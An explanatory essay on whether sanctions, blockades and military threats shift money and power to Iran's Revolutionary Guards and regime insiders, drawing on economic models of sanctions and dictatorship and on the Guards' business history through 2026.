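# Do sanctions and foreign threats strengthen security services and regime insiders?

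## What does it mean to say that sanctions and threats enrich a regime's security services?

Governments that want to weaken a hostile regime without occupying the country can cut off its trade, freeze its officials' bank accounts, sabotage its weapons plants or threaten to bomb it. They expect a poorer or more frightened regime to change its policy, or to fall. Critics have long argued that much of this pressure instead moves money and power to the soldiers, secret police and smugglers the regime depends on, while merchants, civilian ministries and ordinary households bear the losses. Iran is the usual example. A similar worry applies to proposals to deter a rival state's bid for dominant artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage it, since the rival's government might hand a threatened project to its military.

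### The forms of pressure

Comprehensive sanctions restrict a whole economy. The American embargo on Iran, for example, bars almost all trade between the two countries, and Washington also penalises foreign banks and companies that do business there. Targeted sanctions name particular people, firms or goods. When the US Treasury lists a person, it blocks any property they have under American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with them. In practice the two kinds overlap. On 8 September 2026 the Treasury listed 27 Iranian airlines, a targeted measure with effects across an industry.

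Sabotage is covert damage to a program, usually by an attacker who does not admit to it. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks to disrupt Iran's nuclear facilities, and Israel assassinated several scientists who worked on the program.

Military pressure includes both the threat and the use of force, and their effects can be hard to separate. AsiaOne's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* (2026) describes President Trump repeatedly threatening massive strikes and then calling them off, while other strikes went ahead. An Iranian commander who gained influence that summer might have owed it to the threats, the strikes or both.

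A naval blockade sits somewhere between sanctions and war. The US Navy closed Iran's ports in April 2026, and The National's *Why Iran's limited economic relief was easy come, easy go* (2026) quotes Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics calling this "the physical enforcement of the sanctions programme". According to the shipping-data firm Kpler, no Iranian tanker left the zone during the blockade, and Iran's oil exports in May were 78 per cent below April's. Under ordinary oil sanctions, some buyers ignore the ban and buy at a discount through middlemen, whereas a blockade stops the oil from being shipped. We therefore cannot assume that findings about how middlemen fared under sanctions also apply to a blockade.

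### Security institutions and regime insiders

The term "security institutions" covers a state's armed forces, intelligence services, secret police and paramilitary forces, and the businesses they own. Regime insiders are people and firms whose wealth depends on access to the rulers, whether or not they hold office. A general with a trading company belongs to both groups, while a minister's cousin with an import licence is only an insider.

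In Iran, the argument centres on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards). The leaders of the 1979 revolution founded it to protect the new order, as a force separate from the regular army, whose loyalty they doubted. It answers to the Supreme Leader, Iran's highest authority, and has its own ground, naval and missile forces, an intelligence service, a volunteer militia and many companies.

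One of those companies is Khatam al-Anbiya, an engineering and construction group that grew out of rebuilding work after the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. It is now one of the country's largest contractors and builds dams, roads and pipelines, often on contracts that the state awards without competing bids. One contract, for a gas pipeline from Asaluyeh on the Gulf coast, was worth $1.3 billion.

Bonyads are large, nominally charitable foundations that own companies and answer to the Supreme Leader or his allies. The Mostazafan Foundation, for instance, has holdings in farming, tourism and industry. The Guards have close ties to the bonyads but do not run them directly. Counting the bonyads as part of the Guards' economy gives a much larger figure for the Guards' share of the Iranian economy, so an estimate of that share is hard to interpret unless it states what it includes.

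The interests of insiders and security institutions can also differ. In November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned four Iranians who, it alleges, helped to sell oil abroad and bring the proceeds home. LB.ua's *США запровадили нові санкції проти Ірану* (2026) describes Mohammad Javad Bavand as a former Guards intelligence officer, Majid Taj as the brother of the president of Iran's football federation, and Mohammadhossein Servati as a Guards brigadier general's son who held senior posts in companies linked to an oil-trading firm. Mojtaba Arabnejad is the son of the head of Mahan Air, a sanctioned airline, according to Fakti.bg's *Техеран настоява за дипломатическо решение*.

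The Treasury also claims that some members of the network kept the money, and that the network still owes the Iranian state billions of dollars from earlier sales. If that is right, sanctions created work for go-betweens, some of whom stole from the regime. Their windfall, a gain they would not have had without foreign pressure, came at the regime's expense. The Treasury is a party to the conflict and has reason to sow distrust among Iranian officials, so its account is an allegation. Still, it is plausible enough that "insiders profit" and "the security services profit" should be treated as separate claims.

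### Richer, relatively richer, or more powerful

The claim that sanctions enrich the Guards may mean that the Guards have more money than before, which is an absolute gain. It may also mean that they have a larger share of the country's income, which is a relative gain and is possible even if total income has shrunk. Or it may mean that they have more political power and get their way more often in Tehran. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

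A security network can lose income in absolute terms while gaining relative to the rest of the economy. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, of which the network earns 20. Under sanctions, the total falls to 80 and the network's income falls to 18. The network has lost a tenth of its income, but its share of the total has risen from 20% to 22.5% because everyone else's income has fallen by more than a fifth, from 80 to 62.

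A network's share of the economy rises whenever its income falls by a smaller proportion than the economy does. In an economy that has shrunk to 80, any income above 16 gives this network a relative gain, but only an income above 20 gives it an absolute one. If its income is between 16 and 20, an official who says sanctions hurt the network and a critic who says they strengthened its position can both cite correct figures.

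The 18 may also include a windfall. Suppose the network's ordinary business shrank from 20 to 13, and it earned another 5 from smuggling that would not exist without sanctions. A journalist who traced the smuggling money would have found real income created by sanctions, but the network would still be 2 worse off than before.

The comparison so far has been with the year before, but the effect of sanctions is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without sanctions, so suppose the economy would have grown to 110. The table adds two guesses about how the network would have fared.

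| | Total income | Network's income | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Under sanctions | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| Without sanctions, if the share had held steady | 110 | 22 | 20% |
| Without sanctions, if the share was already climbing | 110 | 27.5 | 25% |

If the network's share would have held steady without sanctions, then sanctions cost it 4 and raised its share by 2.5 percentage points. If friendly ministers were already steering contracts to the network and its share would have reached 25%, then sanctions cost it 9.5 and lowered its share by 2.5 points. The observed figures are the same in both cases. This problem arises for Iran because the Guards were building up their businesses in the 1990s, well before the United Nations imposed any sanctions.

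Showing an absolute gain requires comparing the network's inflation-adjusted income over several years with an estimate of what it would have earned without the pressure. Even the actual income is hard to establish for the Guards, because they publish no accounts that outsiders can check and smugglers hide theirs. Showing a relative gain also requires knowing the size of the whole economy, including the black market. If trade moves from licensed importers to smugglers, part of it drops out of the official statistics, and a share calculated from those statistics will be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

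Researchers can estimate the missing comparison by comparing a sanctioned country with a weighted blend of similar unsanctioned countries. They can also stay within one country and compare firms that have links to the security forces with firms that do not, as sanctions tighten and loosen. Both methods are complicated by the fact that governments do not choose their targets at random. They tend to sanction regimes that are already militarised or heading that way, so a powerful security service may be among the causes of the sanctions as well as a possible result.

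Claims about political power need evidence about who gets appointed, whose budget survives a bad year, and who wins when a civilian ministry and the security forces disagree. Income is a poor substitute for this evidence, because a force may lose money and still gain influence if a frightened ruler depends on it more. A smuggler's new wealth may even weaken him, since the ruler can prosecute him at any time.

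A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Turani (2026), in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*, reported that elements within the Guards considered it an unacceptable concession for an interim agreement with Washington to freeze uranium enrichment levels and let international inspectors return to damaged nuclear sites. Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei authorised the agreement anyway, but recorded his reservations. This seems to count against the idea that the Guards hold a veto. But Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the chief negotiator whom hardliners were denouncing as a traitor, is a former Guards commander, so one could as easily describe the dispute as a quarrel among current and former Guards.

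### A timeline of pressure on Iran

American sanctions on Iran date from the hostage crisis of 1979. The timeline begins in 2006, when the UN Security Council first imposed its own.

| Date | Event | Form of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to June 2010 | The Security Council adopts four rounds of sanctions over Iran's nuclear program | Multilateral sanctions, mostly targeted |
| 2012 | The United States and the European Union move against Iran's oil exports and banks | Close to comprehensive sanctions |
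| July 2015 | Iran accepts limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States and other powers | Relief from sanctions |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the 2015 deal, restores its sanctions and calls the policy "maximum pressure" | Comprehensive sanctions |
| June 2025 | Israel, and then the United States, bomb Iranian nuclear sites in a twelve-day war | Force |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return through "snapback", a procedure for restoring them if Iran breaks the 2015 deal | Multilateral sanctions |
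| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran and kill Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei | Force |
| April 2026 | A ceasefire begins on 8 April; the US Navy blockades Iran's ports from 13 April | Blockade |
| June 2026 | An interim deal lifts the blockade and suspends American oil sanctions | Partial relief |
| July 2026 | Washington restores the oil sanctions, the ceasefire collapses and the blockade resumes | Sanctions, force and blockade |
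| Late August 2026 | Washington turns towards economic pressure, in a campaign that it names Operation Economic Outcast | Sanctions and blockade |
| 1 December 2026 | Talks remain deadlocked | Sanctions, blockade and the threat of force |

Vice President Vance said the interim deal was about a page and a half long, according to Geo News' *US and Iran 'electronically' sign ceasefire agreement, details remain unclear* (2026). It extended the ceasefire by 60 days, provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and left the nuclear questions for later. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) dates the signing to 14 June, while The National dates it to 17 June. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that American officials read the draft aloud to journalists and said it would waive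 sanctions without permanently ending them. The UN sanctions were a separate obstacle because removing them depended on the Security Council, which Arab News described as deeply divided.

The oil waiver was to run for 60 days, until 21 August, according to The Citizen's *US waives Iran sanctions*. Washington revoked it on 7 July after Iran attacked three tankers in the strait (CBS News, *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*, 2026). Iran therefore had about two weeks of relief and a ten-day wind-down, which was far too short for foreign companies to return or for smugglers to lose their trade. This makes the episode nearly useless as a test of whether relief undoes insiders' gains. The 2015 deal is a much better test because it gave Iran more than two years of relief.

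In late October Qatar gave Tehran a draft deal with a seven-day schedule of steps for both sides, according to Al-Monitor's *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026). By 1 December the two governments were still only exchanging messages through intermediaries. At that date, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers through the strait, while Iran demanded that ships follow its own route and coordinate their passage with its armed forces. UN sanctions, American sanctions and the blockade were all in force after months of bombing, so sanctions are only one possible cause of any change in the Guards' wealth or influence during 2026.

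## How can foreign pressure shift money and power to regime insiders?

Sanctions reduce trade, so they should leave almost everyone in the target country poorer. Some people can still gain, because sanctions also raise prices, drive away competitors and give a ruler reasons to favour his soldiers and police. This can happen in at least five ways, which need not occur together.

### Scarcity rents at the border

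An embargo makes foreign goods scarce, so anyone who can still import them sells them for more. Economists call the extra income a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, earned through scarcity or privileged access.

Suppose a machine part costs $100 abroad. Before the embargo, importers spend $5 on transport and sell the part for $115, earning $10. Under the embargo it sells for $160. A private trader must now spend $60 on false papers, a longer route and bribes, so he earns nothing and leaves the trade. An officer who controls the crossing can let his own lorries through. He spends $30 on top of the purchase price and earns $30.

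The buyer pays $45 more than before. The officer spends $25 of this on extra costs and keeps $20 as extra profit, so the buyer loses more than twice what the officer gains.

The officer profits because his costs are lower than his rivals'. If he charged $170, a private trader could earn $10 on each part and would return. But the officer also polices the crossing and can seize the traders' goods. If seizures raise their costs from $60 to $80, he can charge up to $180 and earn $50 on each part. He therefore has a motive to enforce the law against his rivals.

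Exports offer similar profits. In *Economic Sanctions in a Dictatorship Model*, the economist Mertens (2000) points out that a boycott pushes the price of a country's exports below the world price, so a middleman can buy cheaply at home and sell at the world price abroad. A ruler could create the same price gaps by restricting trade himself. Mertens argues that the ruler would then have to pay for enforcement and would lose support at home, whereas foreign sanctions can give him the rents without that expense or loss of support.

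### Contracts and assets that departing firms leave

Foreign companies that leave under pressure often have to sell quickly, and other foreigners may be unable or unwilling to buy, which leaves only local bidders. A bidder with a loan from a state bank and a friend in the ministry that approves the sale has an advantage.

The windfall depends on what the asset can earn under sanctions, which may be far less than it earned before. If an insider pays $40 million for a factory that was once worth $100 million and is now worth $70 million to a local owner, he gains $30 million. If the factory cannot run without imported parts and is worth only $30 million, he loses $10 million. Contracts carry a similar risk, since a local builder may take over a pipeline project from a foreign one and then be unable to get the compressors.

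When a foreign firm leaves a country, it may also lose some political influence there. *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 2000) describes how foreign companies in South Africa under apartheid paid higher wages and promoted black employees, partly to escape criticism at home. Foreign firms facing sanctions can also lobby the host government to change its policy. Kaempfer and Lowenberg prefer threats and gradual measures partly because rapid comprehensive sanctions force these firms out and end the lobbying.

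### State compensation of sanctioned insiders

When a foreign government freezes an insider's bank account, his own government can make up the loss with a contract, a tax break or a cheap loan, as Russia did for some of its sanctioned companies. *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) formally models this response. In the model, if a government can move money between domestic groups at low cost, targeted sanctions lead it to redistribute more to the groups they hit. Davis concludes that targeted sanctions are suited to use against governments with little capacity to redistribute, for instance because they cannot raise much tax.

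Compensation does not by itself make insiders richer. One who loses $10 million abroad and receives $8 million from the treasury is still $2 million worse off, and taxpayers have covered most of his loss. A freeze may also make him more dependent on the ruler, because he can no longer use money held in London, for example, to leave the country or fund the ruler's rivals.

### Larger budgets and wider powers

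Foreign pressure leaves a state with less money to spend (the income effect) but gives it more reason to spend on defence (the security effect). Farzanegan (2023) concludes in *Economic Sanctions and Military Expenditure in Iran* that the income effect was larger in Iran, so military spending fell.

When foreign pressure cuts state revenue, military spending rises only if the military's share of the budget grows by more than enough to offset the loss. If revenue falls by a fifth, that share must rise by a quarter just to keep military spending at its old level. Generals will have to take the money from pensions, schools or subsidies, whose defenders also have a claim on the ruler.

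Farzanegan describes how the threat can also come from within the country. A government that has lost oil income may cut subsidies and raise taxes. This can provoke unrest, and the government may then spend more on security to protect itself. Needing taxes could also have the opposite effect, by forcing the government to listen to taxpayers, who may prefer schools to missiles. He calls the evidence that sanctions improve political institutions "limited and fragile".

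A ruler who fears sabotage can let his intelligence service vet engineers, approve imports or buy forbidden parts through front companies. Granting these powers may cost the treasury very little. Neither the powers nor profits from smuggling appear in the defence budget, so a fall in official military spending does not show that the security services have lost power or income.

### Dependence on rations and jobs

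A family that loses its private income may have to turn to the state for food or work. Officials who run ration offices or state factories can then punish dissent by withholding food or wages. According to Mertens, during the sanctions of the 1990s much of Serbia's professional middle class left, the regime took back central control of distributing goods, and some of the unemployed poor found work in the army.

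A ruler may deepen the shortages on purpose. *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin 2013) models a revolt that disrupts public services and costs citizens some of their income while it lasts. A household with an income of $100 might accept a loss of $10 for the chance of a better government, but a household with $20 might go hungry if it lost the same amount. By cutting services that help people earn a living, the ruler lowers their incomes and leaves them less able to bear the losses from a revolt.

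In Oechslin's model, rulers starve the population to buy time while they look for a safe place of exile. Oechslin's examples are Haiti, where the military authorities of 1991–94 destroyed farm infrastructure and impounded medicine, and Iraq, whose government placed its own embargo on about 3.1 million people in the north. These actions fit the model, but they do not establish the motive. Soldiers may have been looting in Haiti, and Baghdad had been fighting the Kurds of northern Iraq long before the sanctions. The strategy also leaves less for the elite to take, because it makes the economy poorer.

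### Sanctions in a contest between interest groups

*The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg 1988) offers a way to work out who gains politically when everyone's income changes at once. It treats the policy that foreigners object to as the outcome of a contest between domestic groups. In Kaempfer and Lowenberg's 2000 restatement of the model, supporters and opponents each spend resources on political pressure. Supporters buy less of the policy, as they would of an ordinary good, when their incomes fall or its price rises. An arms embargo, for example, raises the price of any policy that needs foreign weapons.

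Sanctions also reduce the incomes of people who oppose the targeted policy. Suppose the policy's supporters have an income of 50, its opponents have 30, and each side spends a tenth of its income on politics. Supporters then outspend opponents by 5 to 3. If sanctions cut the supporters' income to 45 and the opponents' to 15, both sides spend less, but the ratio rises to 4.5 to 1.5, or three to one. The policy is therefore safer even though the country is poorer. If sanctions instead cut the supporters' income to 25 and the opponents' only to 27, opponents slightly outspend supporters.

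In this model, the political effect of sanctions therefore depends on which groups bear the economic damage, and the total damage is a poor guide to it. Kaempfer and Lowenberg give the example of cigarettes in South Africa, on which white people spent three times as large a share of their income as black people did. Stopping cigarette exports to the country would have mainly hurt the group that supported apartheid, though the damage would have been small.

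In 1992 the same economists added a signalling effect. Sanctions show a regime's opponents that outsiders support them, which makes joining the opposition seem more worthwhile. A measure with almost no economic cost can therefore weaken a regime while creating few rents for smugglers.

Small groups also organise more easily. *Sanctioning South Africa* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 1989) argues that producers in the sanctioning countries lobby more effectively than consumers because a small group can more easily stop its members from leaving the work to others. The same reasoning suggests that a dozen importers who profit from an embargo will defend their position more effectively than millions of customers will challenge it.

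Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, credit the 1988 model with showing that the distribution of pressure matters, but criticise it for leaving out time. The model is static and compares one political balance with another, so it cannot show how an officer who spends his smuggling profits on ships and warehouses may keep his advantage after prices fall.

### Sanctions against a dictator

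The idea of a contest between interest groups fits less well in a country where the ruler can jail one side. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, Wintrobe (1990) proposed an economic model of dictatorship in which the ruler produces power from repression and loyalty. Repression requires police, courts and prisons. Loyalty comes from people who receive contracts, posts or other favours from the ruler and know he can take them away.

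Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens (2004), in *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator*, adapted this model to include sanctions and opposition groups. Mertens's paper of 2000 works through an extension of the same kind. The dictator wants both power and personal consumption. Write π for power, L for loyalty, R for repression, and P_L and P_R for their prices. To reach a chosen level of power π*, he looks for the cheapest mix:

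minimise P_L × L + P_R × R, subject to π(L, R) = π*

Harsher repression makes it more dangerous to support the opposition, so the ruler can buy people's loyalty for less, at least until the repression starts to frighten loyal citizens as well. This saving offsets part of the price of each extra unit of repression.

He pays for power and consumption from a budget B(π, q, s), where q is the strength of the opposition and s is the severity of the sanctions. Mertens assumes that a stronger opposition reduces the budget, because organised opponents can avoid taxes and confiscation. He also assumes that sanctions increase it, because the ruler's share of the sanctions rents exceeds the taxes that he loses. Sanctions affect the two prices as well:

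| Effect of sanctions | Price of loyalty | Price of repression |
|---|---|---|
| The population becomes poorer | Rises, because people resent the government | Falls, because people have fewer means to resist |
| The opposition becomes stronger, if it captures rents | Rises | Rises |
| Direct effect | Falls if people rally to the ruler or insiders seek rents from him; rises if he looks weak | Rises if the embargo covers police equipment |

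The outcome depends on whether the opposition can capture some of the rents. If rebels hold a border town and run its smuggling, for example, they grow stronger, and both loyalty and repression become more expensive for the ruler. If this also reduces his budget, his power and the level of repression fall, and he may lack the power to survive. A large enough gain in his own rents or a surge of patriotic support could cancel the effect.

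If the opposition is small and confined to the capital, where it can't profit from smuggling, the ruler's budget grows and an impoverished population costs less to police. If people also rally to him, their loyalty costs him less to buy, and he uses more loyalty and more repression to gain power. If they blame him instead, loyalty costs more and he relies more heavily on repression. Mertens calls this the worst outcome for the population.

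Much depends on the assumption that rents exceed lost revenue. Mertens defends it by arguing that most autocracies rely little on income tax. That defence is weak for an oil exporter, because an oil embargo directly cuts the state's main source of income. He reports an estimate that sanctions may have cut Iraq's revenues by 90%, yet concludes that they raised Saddam Hussein's budget. Both could be true if "budget" means only the money Saddam personally controlled, but Mertens gives no figures for that money.

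How a dictator responds to economic decline also depends on his aims. Wintrobe distinguishes a "tin-pot" ruler, who wants only enough power to keep enjoying his palaces and bank accounts, from a "totalitarian" one, who wants as much power as possible. When the economy declines, loyalty becomes harder to buy. The tin-pot ruler represses more to stay in office, while the totalitarian ruler has to settle for less power and represses less. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, Wintrobe thought the last Shah of Iran made the classic tin-pot error of relaxing repression as the economy worsened.

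The model also treats the ruler as a single decision-maker, although his officers have their own interests. A smuggling monopoly secures an officer's loyalty only if the ruler can revoke the monopoly. If the officer has his own men at the border crossing and his savings abroad, the smuggling income may make him more independent of the ruler.

### Why insiders may still lose

Total profit can fall even when profit on each sale rises, if sales drop far enough. Suppose the officer at the crossing had a legal import business before the embargo and sold 1,000 parts a year at a profit of $10 each, or $10,000. If his profit rises to $30 a part, he needs to sell at least 334 to do better. If he sells 400, he earns $12,000. If customers are so poor that he sells only 300, he earns $9,000, less than before the embargo, even if he now controls the whole market.

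Evasion also reduces profits. Middlemen charge for their risk, cargoes disappear, and a buyer who knows the seller has few other customers can demand a discount. Mertens notes that in Haiti, much of the profit went to firms in the neighbouring Dominican Republic because the Haitians had few other suppliers.

Scarcity may not last, either. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024), in *Political Economy of International Sanctions*, explain that much of the cost of sanctions comes from adjusting to them, and that this cost falls as a country finds new suppliers, investors and customers. New suppliers should also narrow the price gap that smugglers profit from, unless insiders control access to those suppliers. The economy as a whole may therefore recover while insiders' profits shrink.

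### What decides the outcome

Control of the border matters most for scarcity rents. The officer in the example earns $30 because he can let his own goods through and stop other people's. If a rival security service controlled the crossing, he might have to pay that service, and the rent would move from one part of the security institutions to another. If rebels controlled it, the rent could finance the opposition.

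Competition from strong private firms can remove much of the rent. A trading house with its own ships, relatives abroad and foreign bank accounts might bring in the part for $35 instead of $60. Competition would then push the price down towards $135 and cut the officer's profit to about $5. Wealth alone may do little to protect the firm, which also needs courts or political allies that can stop the officer from seizing its goods. Where private business was already weak, the security institutions face fewer competitors for both smuggling and the contracts of departing foreigners.

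The effect of tighter enforcement depends on whom it reaches. If foreign banks close the accounts of small private traders but miss the officer's front companies, his rivals' costs rise and he can charge more. If investigators find his supplier and his cost per part rises from $30 to $55, while private traders still spend $60, he can earn only $5 on each part. A blockade that lets nothing through ends the trade, though anyone who already holds stock can still sell it at a very high price.

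Wider participation by other countries also has mixed effects. When the United States alone restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina gained from the higher price the Soviets paid. If every government joins an embargo, only illegal trade remains, and Kaempfer and Lowenberg argue that merchants in the target country then capture more of the rents. They also held that multilateral sanctions succeed no more often than unilateral ones, but Bapat and Morgan (2009) found in a newer dataset that multilateral sanctions succeed more often. Multilateral sanctions can both enrich merchants in the target country and succeed more often, since a government may give in while its smugglers are still profiting.

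How dictatorships change their spending under sanctions depends on the type of regime. Gutmann and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Abel Escribà-Folch showing that military regimes spend more on goods and services, a category that includes weapons and soldiers' pay. Single-party regimes spend more on subsidies and transfers, and personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army behind them, cut spending of every kind. A military ruler is therefore the most likely to pass a windfall on to his soldiers through the budget, while a personalist ruler may leave his soldiers to find their own income.

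Enforcement can change the effect of sanctions during a single episode, as it did in Haiti. According to Mertens, while goods were still getting through the embargo, the military rulers took the smuggling profits on their side of the border, and repression increased. In 1993 the United Nations added an oil and arms embargo and tightened enforcement, which left the rulers little profit to offset the damage to the economy. They then signed an agreement to let the elected president return. They broke it after the UN lifted the sanctions too early, and it took an American military operation in 1994 to remove them.

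## How did Iran's Revolutionary Guards become so large in the economy?

Several of these mechanisms have operated in Iran at different times, alongside causes that had little to do with foreign pressure. The Guards first went into business on a large scale because an Iranian president wanted to use their engineers.

### Reconstruction after 1988

During the Iran–Iraq War the Guards built up engineering and logistics units to supply their own forces. When the war ended in 1988, whole regions needed rebuilding and the engineers had less to do. President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who took office the next year, put them to work on reconstruction. Article 147 of Iran's constitution encourages the regular army to help with such work. As Valadbaygi explains in *Beyond the IRGC* (2025), Rafsanjani's administration read the article as covering the Guards too, and this led to Khatam al-Anbiya, the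 Guards' construction firm.

Rafsanjani also had political reasons. Jalilvand (2026), in *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state*, writes that Rafsanjani wanted to steer the Guards away from politics, where the war had made them influential, and to stop them from sabotaging his efforts at reconciliation with the West. Valadbaygi describes a pact in which the Guards and the bonyads helped him curb the Islamist left, the loudest critics of economic liberalisation, and he exempted the bonyads from privatisation in return. In both accounts he traded economic favours for cooperation, much as the ruler in Wintrobe's model buys loyalty. Neither account includes sanctions among his reasons.

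The bonyads, or foundations, already had very large businesses. After 1979, revolutionary courts confiscated the property of the royal family and the old elite and gave much of it to the bonyads. By the mid-1980s, according to Valadbaygi, the Mostazafan Foundation alone owned almost 2,800 properties, more than 470 farms and about 540 companies in industry, mining, building, trade and services. Any estimate that combines the Guards with the bonyads includes this wealth, most of which came from the revolution rather than from sanctions.

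President Mohammad Khatami (1997–2005) tried to shrink the foundations. His government listed more than 1,000 of their companies for privatisation, but the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that can veto laws and bar candidates from elections, blocked the plan. The Mostazafan Foundation privatised only a handful of its 400 or so firms.

### Privatisation under Ahmadinejad

According to Valadbaygi, the Guards still had a modest role in the economy when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in 2005. They became dominant largely because of a change in the law on who could own state companies.

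Article 44 of the constitution had reserved most of the economy for the state. In 2004 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei ratified a new interpretation that limited the government to making policy and supervising. In 2006 he allowed private firms, cooperatives and "public, non-governmental" bodies to own up to 80 per cent of the shares in major state sectors, including banking, energy and telecommunications. The government counted the bonyads and the Guards' investment funds as public but non-governmental, so it could transfer a company from a civilian ministry to the Guards and call this privatisation.

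The Guards acquired shares through several financial arms, including the Sepah Cooperative Foundation, which controlled investment groups. Another, Ansar, grew into a national bank with more than 600 branches and about six million customers. The Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, had its own foundation with investments in petrochemicals, banking and services. Kohlmann reports in *Iran's economic woes expose regime's tight grip* (2026) that the Guards now hold a dominant stake in Iran's largest telecommunications operator.

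Political patronage drove the Guards' economic expansion. Two-thirds of Ahmadinejad's first cabinet came from the military and security forces, and most of those ministers were former Guards or Basij officers. Khamenei ratified the new reading of Article 44 two years before the Security Council imposed any sanctions, so UN sanctions cannot explain it, though they may have sped up the transfers that followed. They also gave officials a justification for the expansion. Khamenei called sanctions an opportunity to build an independent national economy, and supporters of the Guards could present their growing role as self-reliance.

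### Projects that foreign companies left

Sanctions had a more direct effect in the gas industry. Shell and Total had planned to help develop South Pars, Iran's part of a huge offshore gas field it shares with Qatar. When they withdrew, the government gave subsidiaries of Khatam al-Anbiya contracts for phases of the field without competitive bidding. The Guards' companies also had access to foreign currency, informal trade routes and armed protection, according to *Iran's Revolutionary Guard control the economy* (Kamiar and Hajdari, 2026). Private Iranian contractors lacked these advantages and were also struggling under sanctions.

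It is harder to say how much of Khatam al-Anbiya's size came from replacing foreign firms. By 2017 it had completed more than 2,500 projects, but these included dams, highways, metro lines, hospitals and farming schemes, many of which an Iranian builder might have won even against foreign competition. Reports as early as 2010 credited it with more than 800 registered companies. Neither number measures profit, since a contractor can lose money on a large project, or collect payment and leave the building to subcontractors.

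### Payment in oil, and Rouhani's failure

The American and European sanctions of 2012 cut Iran's oil exports and shut its banks out of SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official who tracked Iranian oil at the time, told Reuters that the government had less cash for its armed forces, so around 2013 it began giving the Guards oil instead (*Iran's Revolutionary Guards extend control over Tehran's oil exports, sources say*, 2024).

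Being paid in oil required the Guards to find buyers, tankers and ways to bring the money home. Nephew said they were "much, much better at smuggling" than the staff of the national oil company, but "just terrible at oil field management". The arrangement gave the Guards a trading business in place of a claim on the budget, and they could keep selling oil after the budget crisis had passed.

The government paid the Guards in bitumen, which is used to surface roads, as well as in oil. According to Iran Open Data's *Iran's Subsidized Bitumen Flows Into Private Pockets*, one provision of the budget for the year from March 2023 set aside free bitumen worth up to about $422 million for recipients including the Guards and several government ministries.

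Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 and promised to confront the military's businesses. He complained that privatisation had moved assets from "an unarmed government" to "a government with arms". Valadbaygi finds that little changed, even after the 2015 nuclear deal eased sanctions. Rouhani had limited power over these businesses because the Guards and the bonyads answered to the Supreme Leader, and the Guardian Council could block his laws as it had blocked Khatami's.

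The Guards' share of the defence budget also rose, from 27 per cent in 2013 to 37.3 per cent in 2023, according to estimates by the defence-intelligence firm Janes. At the higher share, the Guards would have received less than in 2013 only if the whole defence budget had shrunk by more than 27 per cent. The period extends into the presidency of Ebrahim Raisi, who succeeded Rouhani in 2021 and had previously run the Imam Reza Shrine Foundation, one of the largest bonyads.

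### Half of the oil exports?

After the United States restored sanctions in 2018, Iran's crude exports fell to around 350,000 barrels a day in 2019. By 2024 they had recovered to about 1.5 million, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news channel in London hostile to the Islamic Republic. Most of the oil went to small private refineries in China. Oil revenue rose from $16 billion in 2020 to $53 billion in 2023, according to American government estimates cited by Reuters.

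The Guards' share of this trade seems to have grown quickly. Reuters reported in December 2024 that they controlled up to 50 per cent of Iran's oil exports, compared with about 20 per cent three years earlier. The figures came from six unnamed Western officials, security experts, and Iranian and trading sources. Three relied on intelligence documents about Iranian shipping, and the others tracked tankers and companies they linked to the Guards. Reuters could not establish the exact extent of the Guards' control.

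"Control" here means running the sale. The Guards and the Quds Force, their arm for operations abroad, receive an allotment of oil from the government, find a buyer, ship the oil and work out how to distribute the proceeds. The National Iranian Oil Company gets a separate allotment, which its trading subsidiary NICO sells. Iran's main tanker company, which belongs to neither the Guards nor NICO, carries some of the Guards' oil and transfers it at sea to ships that the Guards operate. On the buying side, the Guards use front companies such as Haokun, a Chinese firm run by former Chinese military officials.

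This does not mean that the Guards own the wells or keep the money. Half of $50 billion would be $25 billion a year. Two security sources told Reuters that the Guards spent around $1 billion a year on their headquarters and daily operations, and another $700 million on Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. Unless those estimates are far too low, most of the proceeds went elsewhere, perhaps to weapons, other state bodies, middlemen or the treasury. Reuters could not trace all of the money.

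Better detection may also partly explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Analysts who track tankers can attribute a cargo to the Guards only after linking the ship or its owner to them. As analysts identify more front companies, the measured share rises even if the Guards sell no more than before. But one person involved in sales to China told Reuters that the Guards and NICO split the revenue roughly evenly, which is separate evidence for the higher figure.

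Iran's budget for 2024 gives a smaller share. Iran International put the armed forces' allotment at a little over 200,000 barrels a day, about a seventh of the 1.5 million exported. If this figure and the one from Reuters are both right, the Guards must have been selling a good deal of oil beyond the military's formal allotment, either for other state bodies or outside the budget.

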